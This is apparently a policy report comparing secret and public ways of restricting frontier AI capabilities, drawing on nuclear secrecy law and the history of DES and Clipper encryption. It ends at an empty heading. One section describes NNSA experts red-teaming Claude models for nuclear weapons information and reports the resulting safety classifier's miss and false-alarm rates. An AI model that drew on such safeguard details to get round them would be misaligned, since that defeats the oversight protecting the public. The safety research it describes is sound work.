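# Restricting AI capability by classified or closed-door decision, compared with public AI regulation

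## Basic concepts of access tiers, secrecy and public regulation

Some AI models can find security flaws in hospital software and write code that exploits them. Hospital technicians could use such a model to repair their systems, but criminals could use it to break in, so someone has to decide who uses it first. In 2026, AI companies and the United States government made such decisions about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Many were closed-door decisions, meaning the decision-makers did not publish their criteria or reasons. Public regulation uses binding rules with published text and thresholds, and provides a way to challenge them.

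In April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld a model named Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Hospitals noticed that they were not included. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said that the partners were mostly big technology and cybersecurity companies, and asked AI developers to include health systems and their software suppliers as soon as possible.

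There is a fair case for giving big software suppliers access first. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the makers of this software should therefore patch first. Hospitals then get the patches without needing access to the model. But medical device firmware is less like the training data, and patching a browser does little to protect an infusion pump. TechTarget reported a concern that widening access quickly could lead to leaks. Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing body, gave the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals use in pirated copies. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June 2026, including some in healthcare. Both before and since, Anthropic has largely chosen the partners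 itself. Fortune (2026) remarked in April that a single company was in effect deciding who got the capability.

### Tiers by user, date, safeguards and country

An access tier is a level of access to a model, defined by who may use it, when, and with which safeguards. Governments often also define tiers by the user's country.

Access tiers based on who the user is can be mild or severe. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a mild version, in which a developer checks its customers' identities, much as banks do, and admits everyone except known scammers, potential terrorists and entities on an American trade blacklist. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, is more severe, giving access only to users Anthropic has vetted.

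A date-based access tier gives different users the same model at different times. Trusted partners are the organisations that receive it before general release, so that they can make repairs first. Their head start ends on its own as other companies develop comparable models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

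Access tiers can apply different safeguards to the same model. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervene. Most users in most fields therefore lose almost nothing by using the lower tier, but the safeguards hinder people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, such as hospital security staff.

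The usual instrument for a tier by country is the export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. On 12 June 2026, for example, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company responded by switching the models off for all customers. Presumably it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough. Without a way to tell users' nationalities, a provider can enforce a tier by country only by cutting off everyone.

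### Closed models and open-weight models

Each of these tiers needs a way to control access. A closed model has one because users reach it only through the servers of its developer or a licensee. The developer can check accounts, filter questions and answers, keep logs, and shut out customers who misbehave. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run it on their own machines, and remove whatever checks came with it. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

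Before release, a developer can tier access to an open-weight model as easily as to any other, by delaying publication or first sharing the weights privately with a few partners. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with sexual images. This limit remains when the weights are copied, though a user with enough data and hardware may be able to train the missing ability back in. It also applies to every user equally, so it doesn't create tiers. After release, neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one, so tiers on closed models depend on server security.

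The American government has reportedly accepted this limit. People briefed on its framework for testing frontier models told Axios that it excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are released (*Scoop*, 2026).

### What may be secret

"Secret rules" is too coarse a phrase for most of the disputes. A restriction has at least four parts that someone may publish or keep back:

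- the test, meaning the tasks and the scoring by which someone measures the model
- the threshold, meaning the result at which the restriction begins
- the individual decision about a particular model or applicant, with its reasons
- the list of those admitted.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that attackers could use detailed hacking benchmarks to evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer who knows the questions can also train its model on them. Publishing a threshold reveals much less. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes following the precedent of export law, where the government for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered a control but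 kept its assessment methods classified. A known threshold may invite developers to stop just short of it, but every tax bracket and speed limit has the same drawback.

The reasons for an individual decision may reveal an unrepaired weakness, so there is a case for withholding some of them, at least for a time. The public learned of the June suspension because Anthropic announced it, but by Anthropic's account even the company did not receive specific details of the security concern. Publishing a list of organisations with access shows thieves where to look for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. A company could still publish its conditions for admission without identifying those who met them.

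Secrecy also takes different legal forms. Officials withhold classified material under national security rules, with penalties for disclosure. Other material is unclassified, but officials or companies do not release it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, produced both kinds. The benchmark for cyber capability is classified, but Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) does not label the framework under which companies submit their models as classified. The White House withheld the framework anyway. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October.

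Officials can stop publishing test results without classifying them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish information on its model reviews. Officials told it to pause the reports, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, whose account Gizmodo relayed. Companies cannot classify information on their own authority, but they can require secrecy by contract. Anthropic at first required nondisclosure agreements from its Glasswing partners and later let them share their security findings with other organisations, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Anthropic could drop that secrecy by its own choice, whereas declassifying material requires a formal decision by an official with the power to do so.

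### Effectiveness and accountability

This report judges restrictions by their effectiveness and accountability. A restriction is effective if it delays or prevents harm and its drawbacks are acceptable. It is accountable if its rules are known, the reasons for it are stated, it can be challenged, and it is subject to an outside check.

Delay matters because a restriction on a closed model can rarely achieve more. Its value depends on how defenders use the time. By June 2026, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Delay does not reduce the danger from a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired, and the danger may grow if word of the flaw leaks.

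Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They consider limits on capability warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Legitimate use is lost when a hospital cannot get the model, and also when a hospital has built a service on the model and loses access overnight. These considerations don't give a numerical measure of the tradeoff, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what is acceptable.

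The four elements of accountability serve different purposes. Known rules let developers and applicants work out in advance how they will be treated. Stated reasons let them see whether the decision followed the rules. A route of challenge lets them take their case to someone other than the original decision-maker. An outside check by a court, legislature or independent auditor covers cases in which the parties would rather stay silent. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to review that depends on discretion and relationships. She wants published thresholds, time limits, written explanations and an appeal to another authority. She makes these demands as an advocate, and a restriction could meet some of them without meeting the rest.

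Effectiveness and accountability are separate standards for judging a restriction. An unpublished list of partners might hold attackers off for a year with nobody accountable for it, and a published rule with full rights of appeal might fail to cover the dangerous model. But secrecy also makes effectiveness harder to judge, because people outside the process lack the information they need. Campus Technology notes that because the whole American process is confidential, customers, smaller developers, researchers and policymakers can hardly assess whether officials apply the rules consistently. Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview were also hard to assess. The case for restricting the model rested on the successes Anthropic presented, but Schneier on Security observed that outsiders could not tell whether these were representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered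 output.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A rule that applies only to the most powerful models needs a way to pick them out. A compute threshold does it by the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs in training the model. For the large language models now in use, a standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters.

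Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The example model's training compute is above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and below 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. With the same number of parameters, it would cross the higher threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the example model would take 19,000 such chips ten weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach it.

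The total number of operations (FLOP) differs from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOPS). The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and even a specialist paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mistakenly describes training thresholds in operations per second.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for AI models. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it with little effort, and the owner of the computers can verify it. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger, and would leave the choice of safeguards mostly to later evaluation.

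The example can also be used to show two weaknesses of counting compute. First, N includes only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many current models are only part of the total. If just 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, the total falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both lines. Second, the count can understate the effect of training after the main run. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the compute of the main run, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model or similar system, but improvements after the main run could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Adding 14% to the example's original total brings it to 4.1 × 10²⁵, still below the higher line. A fivefold gain, however, would make the model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶, well above that line. Those estimates date from 2024, but in 2026 De Mooy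 still lists low-compute steps of this kind among the ways to get past a threshold.

The compute threshold also becomes outdated. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months, while better methods let smaller runs reach the same ability. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and argues that the focus on operations is misplaced, because small models can set the frontier too. It also raises a bigger problem for public regulation: most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training compute, so outsiders often have to guess which models exceed the threshold, even though the threshold itself is public.

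A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. For instance, a regulator could set the threshold at completing the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview has completed it, and it would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the estimate that TechTarget cites. Capabilities are much more closely tied than compute to the harm that worries people, and Heim and Koessler accept that they are a better guide to risk. But nobody knows whether a model crosses the threshold until it has been built and tested, and the result depends on the tools and the number of attempts that the testers allow. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, which is the main reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute limits, prefers compute as a measure, though it is cruder.

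The choice of threshold therefore affects accountability as well as accuracy. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model, so she would add a public screen based on compute or capability to any classified tests. A published compute threshold makes that prediction possible, while a published capability threshold does so only roughly, because the developer must forecast what the model will be able to do. If the capability threshold is classified, the developer has to ask the government, even after it has finished and tested the model.

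## Nuclear secrecy and classified nuclear testing of AI models

The case for secrecy by law is strongest for nuclear weapons. A mistake could kill millions of people, and hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories has a legitimate use for a bomb design, so the public loses little when designs are secret. The United States has kept them secret by law since 1946. Since 2024, its nuclear weapons agency has also tested AI models in secret, and some people have proposed classifying AI research itself.

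### Restricted Data

Information usually becomes classified when an official decides that it should, but the Atomic Energy Act makes a whole category of information secret automatically. This category, Restricted Data, covers all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, such data is secret from the moment someone works it out, whether they are at a weapons laboratory, a university or a magazine. Lawyers call this information "born secret".

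Access to classified information requires both a clearance and a "need to know". The government grants a clearance after a background investigation, and the clearance covers material up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. A need to know is a work-related reason to see the particular material, so a clearance alone does not entitle a reactor engineer to browse warhead designs.

The Act's definition of secret information is public, and the Department of Energy keeps a public list of what it has declassified. But the information that remains secret is not public, so a writer who works from library books can't check whether a guess matches it without asking the government.

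There is some evidence that nuclear secrecy has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of AI restrictions, describes an episode from before the Act. Around 1940, physicists in America voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The secrecy mattered only because of the German error, since a correct measurement would have given them the same information. The later record is also hard to interpret. Nine states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have one, but plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to get that this might be true without any secrecy about designs.

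### The Progressive case and prior restraint

In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a temporary order on 9 March, and then with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, meant to last until a full decision.

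An order of this kind is a prior restraint, which means the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. The threat of punishment can frighten writers, but those who accept the risk can still publish, and readers can then judge whether the government was right to object. Under a prior restraint, readers never see the text. American courts therefore presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Two of the justices supported a test that requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm to justify a prior restraint.

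Warren gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He doubted that the ideas were as easy to find as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years, by his count, after the first American test. He also distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no specific statute covered. He ultimately ruled for the ban because a court could later correct a wrongful ban, whereas wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

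Warren's reasoning is weakest where it moves from possible to certain harm. He found that the article "could" shorten another country's work, and then that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage by doing so. Saving a country a few years on a bomb it may never build is a serious concern, but hardly an immediate one. If a court accepts that reasoning, a very large possible harm can make up for a low or unknown probability.

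The two sides also disagreed about whether there was a secret to protect. According to affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic concept took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could derive it from public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe swore for the government that it was not in the public literature. Warren declined to appoint experts to advise the court because he thought they would only add more opinions. He proposed mediation by a five-person panel, whose members would have needed security clearances, but the parties did not agree to it.

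The restraint also made arguing against it difficult. In a recording from MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could neither discuss the article's contents nor confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain in public what the case was about.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the case because a newspaper, the Press Connection, had printed a letter with information about the bomb, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* No higher court ruled on whether Congress may make a private person's own deductions secret, or on how much public material someone may combine before the result becomes Restricted Data. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. The born-secret rule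 remains law largely because no one has tested it since.

### Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge

Because of nuclear secrecy, AI company staff without access to Restricted Data cannot tell whether a model's alarming answer about bomb design is correct. In April 2024 Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous answers out of them. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

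After a year of red-teaming, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, describes the steps:

1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
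2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations, and NNSA did not have to show Anthropic weapons data, which stayed classified. Anthropic's post describes the method and gives the classifier's test scores, but it does not list the indicators or report what the red team got out of the models. The public therefore does not know how dangerous the models would be without the classifier.

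In that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. Every error was a missed weapons query, so if h is the share of harmful prompts,

0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and about 80 harmless. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, which is a good result, but the sample is small. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to almost 4%.

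Even a low false alarm rate matters, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 100,000 conversations touched on the subject and 100 of them were about building a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of those 100. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of its traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts, though Anthropic gives no numbers for it.

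The published results for 2026 contain little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers radiological and nuclear risks in less than a page and biological risks in about twelve. Part of the reason is probably that biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data.

The partnership also depended on politics. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* traces the order to a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous lethal weapons. Neither issue concerns whether Claude can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Yet Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, wrote that the dispute might affect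 the nuclear work, and it is unclear what became of it. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order, but that agreement lets the military use its models on classified networks and does not replace nuclear testing. The NNSA (2026) cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, launched with Amazon in June, does not replace it either, although such a system might make future tests easier to host. Anthropic had offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they could choose whether to adopt it. If the government considers these tests essential, a voluntary arrangement with one company is an unreliable way to secure them.

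### Proposals to classify AI research

The NNSA partnership keeps nuclear facts secret and leaves AI research open. Some proposals would go further and classify the research that makes models more capable. Mark and Scher examine how such a law might let agencies classify certain kinds of AI research, including research outside government. Scientists could publish classified work only after officials declassified it. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from hostile states and criminals, and to slow progress towards systems that nobody can control.

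They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent but does not cover AI. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also expect Congress to give an agency a clear mandate before it takes on a matter of such importance.

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects academic research and probably commercial research too. Labeling a paper "classified" does not by itself restrain anyone, but a court order against publishing it would be a prior restraint like the one in the Progressive case. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to justify such an order. In 1979 it could cite the known destructive power of hydrogen bombs. They wrote in September 2025 that no one had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a restraint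 based on a speculative risk, however large.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about approval regulation, under which a developer needs a licence before it releases a model. Courts treat a licence for speech as an administrative prior restraint and allow it if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If officials regulate what a model does without regard to what it says, courts may waive these safeguards and require only an important public interest. But a test of whether a model writes out instructions for a bioweapon looks at content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher believe the government could meet this standard, because the Supreme Court has allowed limits on speech that might help terrorists without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

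Mark and Scher draw on litigation over encryption code to argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. This makes it legally easier for the government to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than to stop a scientist from explaining how to train one.

The safeguards for licences closely resemble De Mooy's demands for security review before release. A licence that depended on a classified threshold would have trouble meeting the requirement of clear standards. Mark and Scher are less supportive of openness in rulemaking. For a major federal rule, White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and final review up to 90 more, while permission to collect information from developers can take over 200 days. They want Congress to grant exemptions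 from all of these steps so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The public would lose little if regulators could skip the paperwork approval, but skipping the comment period would remove outsiders' chance to point out mistakes before a rule binds anyone.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Even with a statute, restricting AI would depend more on classification than restricting nuclear weapons does. Someone who learns a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and an industry to use it. Advanced AI chips are expensive and the United States restricts their export, but companies around the world buy them for ordinary business. Mark and Scher expect the hardware barrier to fall as methods improve and training needs less specialised hardware. They also concede that monitoring compliance with secrecy would be extremely difficult when people can share, and even develop,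 AI on personal computers.

The secret is also harder to define in AI than in nuclear weapons. The disputed idea in the Progressive case fitted into eleven lines, and NNSA could write a list that separates bomb-making from nuclear medicine. The classifier is therefore a promising template for other narrow dangers, such as the production of particular chemical weapons, but a poor one for hacking, where legitimate work can look like an attack. AI research is broader still, since many training methods are graduate course material and an improvement that makes a model better at chemistry may also make it better at translation. A law that classified such methods would cover much of computer science.

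An American secrecy law cannot stop a laboratory in China or France from finding the same method independently, and the government can't count on its rivals to get the measurement wrong, as the Germans did with graphite. Meanwhile, American researchers could no longer check or build on each other's work. Secrecy might delay rivals by months, and Warren was right that time can matter a great deal. But the government controlled the American weapons programme and knew what it was protecting, whereas private companies do most frontier AI research, so officials would have to learn of a discovery before they could enforce its secrecy.

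The public could also judge the case for nuclear secrecy. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so people already knew why bomb designs were dangerous, even though very few could read one. Much of the evidence that an AI model is dangerous comes from tests by its developer or the government. If those tests are classified, as with the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, citizens cannot see the evidence that is supposed to justify the secrecy. They may not even know whose models are being tested. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the deputy director of the National Security Agency, which has a key role in that testing, did not say which companies take part.

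## Encryption: secret design and published export limits

The NSA also helped judge a commercial technology in the 1970s, when the American government chose a standard method of encrypting unclassified data. Much of the record is now public, so readers can compare what the agency knew with what it told outsiders.

Encryption scrambles a message with an algorithm, which is a fixed procedure, and a key, which is a string of ones and zeros. An attacker who lacks the key can try every possible one, an approach called brute force. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. But a bad algorithm lets an attacker find the key without trying every value.

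### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for designs for an encryption standard. Few people outside government knew much about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate them. The bureau chose an algorithm from IBM, which had been working to protect messages between banks and cash machines, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, security had to depend only on the secrecy of the key, because the bureau would publish the algorithm. It did, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for the design secret.

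Critics worried about DES's key, which at 56 bits looked short, and about its S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could solve DES like a set of linear equations, so a hidden flaw in them could ruin the whole cipher. At a government workshop in 1977, IBM would not share all of its design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM explained that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company to keep quiet. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that only the NSA could use.

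Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reason. By 1974 the IBM team, to which he belonged, knew of an unpublished attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has two messages encrypted under the same unknown key and studies the difference between them. DES mixes each part of a message with part of the key before it reaches an S-box, but the key cancels out of the difference:

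(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the two pieces of message, k is the piece of key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing the key. If the S-box turns that difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict the next step, follow the pattern through the cipher's 16 rounds, and recover the key.

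The designers made such patterns rare. For any given input difference, an S-box has 32 possible input pairs, and the designers allowed at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. The attacker's prediction is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each S-box the difference reaches. The designers also made differences spread, aiming for an average of at least 1.6 affected S-boxes per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds an attacker has to predict. If these S-boxes behave independently, the whole pattern holds with probability at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

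Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. It was impractical against DES because the attacker had to choose about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages and have a machine that held the secret key encrypt them all. The S-boxes, the tables that had drawn suspicion, had been protecting users. SolarSPELL, an educational library, notes that randomly chosen S-boxes would have been much weaker.

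It is still unclear who deserves the credit for the S-boxes in DES. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with them and had not tampered with the design. But in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, says, "We had to change the S-boxes." George had spent a year piecing the story together from old documents and found that the different teams' notes did not all agree.

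The key's short length was a real weakness. According to an NSA account quoted by SolarSPELL, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56. A 56-bit key takes 256 times as long to search as a 48-bit key, but only 1/256 as long as a 64-bit key. In 1978 the committee told the public only that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

The key length was public, so outsiders could estimate how long a search for a key would take. At a workshop in 1976, government officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could complete the search in between six months and ten years, and one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the committee consulted considered DES safe for five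 to ten years. That forecast was reasonable, but the government kept the standard for more than twenty years.

In 1998 EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours. EFF was somewhat lucky, since a search of every key at that speed would take

2⁵⁶ / (8.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 819,000 seconds, or about 9.5 days,

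and the machine had covered only about a quarter of them. On average it would need a little under five days. Officials had claimed that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to decrypt one message. By then, as Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, recalls, many people already believed that the NSA could search all the keys, but EFF's was the first unclassified machine to do it.

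The NSA had a decent reason not to explain the S-boxes. Doing so would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and keeping it secret gave the United States an advantage for about 16 years. But the agency also didn't explain why it wanted a shorter key, and outsiders could not tell whether the two silences had different motives. They distrusted the improved S-boxes as much as the weaker key, and remained suspicious for years after DES came into use.

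### Clipper and the Advanced Encryption Standard

In 1993 the government tried a more secretive approach. AT&T had announced a telephone scrambler based on DES, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded the company to replace DES with the Clipper chip, which contained a classified NSA algorithm called Skipjack, and promised to buy a large number of the telephones. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, but the government held a copy of each chip's own key, an arrangement called key escrow. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how a wiretap would work:

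1. Before a call, the two chips exchanged a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the sender's serial number (32 bits), the key for that call in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits).
2. Police intercepted the LEAF and unlocked it with a secret key common to all the chips, which gave them the serial number.
3. Two separate agencies each supplied half of the key belonging to that chip.
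4. Police combined the halves, recovered the key for the call, and decrypted the conversation.

Users who wanted to avoid wiretaps had a reason to send a false LEAF, so the receiving chip would not work until it received a valid one. But the receiver could check only the checksum. It could not check the serial number or the encrypted call key because it did not have the other chip's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, experimented with a related card that the NSA had given him and found that he could submit LEAFs until one passed. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so random guessing takes about that many attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. The user then had Skipjack's protection and a LEAF that was useless to the police.

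NIST (1994) replied that the technology had achieved its basic aim of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That was true for people who used the Clipper chip as intended, but someone worried about the police was more likely to cheat or, since Clipper was voluntary, to buy another product.

Classification didn't prevent the mistake in Clipper's checksum and probably made it harder to catch. Most public criticism concerned politics or the Skipjack algorithm, which outsiders could not examine. Blaze didn't need to know how Skipjack worked, but he did need the card, a briefing and permission to publish, all of which the NSA gave him. Clipper would probably have failed even with a sound checksum. Blaze points out that the database of keys would have attracted thieves, and that Clipper required expensive hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. Only AT&T ever produced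 a full product based on Clipper.

NIST chose the successor to DES through a public competition. It announced the project in 1997 and accepted 15 designs from around the world. Jackson (2000), in *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*, reports that cryptographers attacked the candidates in two rounds before NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA took part again, but this time NIST published the agency's report on the finalists' hardware performance in May 2000, while the competition was still under way. NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) as a federal standard in November 2001, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. EFF's machine would need about 10²⁰ years to search all 128-bit keys.

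The competition gave the government a cipher that people had reason to trust, even though its designers were foreign. By 2020 NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of it. But the bureau could hardly have run such a contest in 1973, when its first call for designs produced almost nothing. As Schneier notes, the first academic cryptographers began by trying to break DES. They could try because the bureau had published the algorithm, and by the 1990s there were enough academic cryptographers to attack 15 candidates.

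### Export limits by key length

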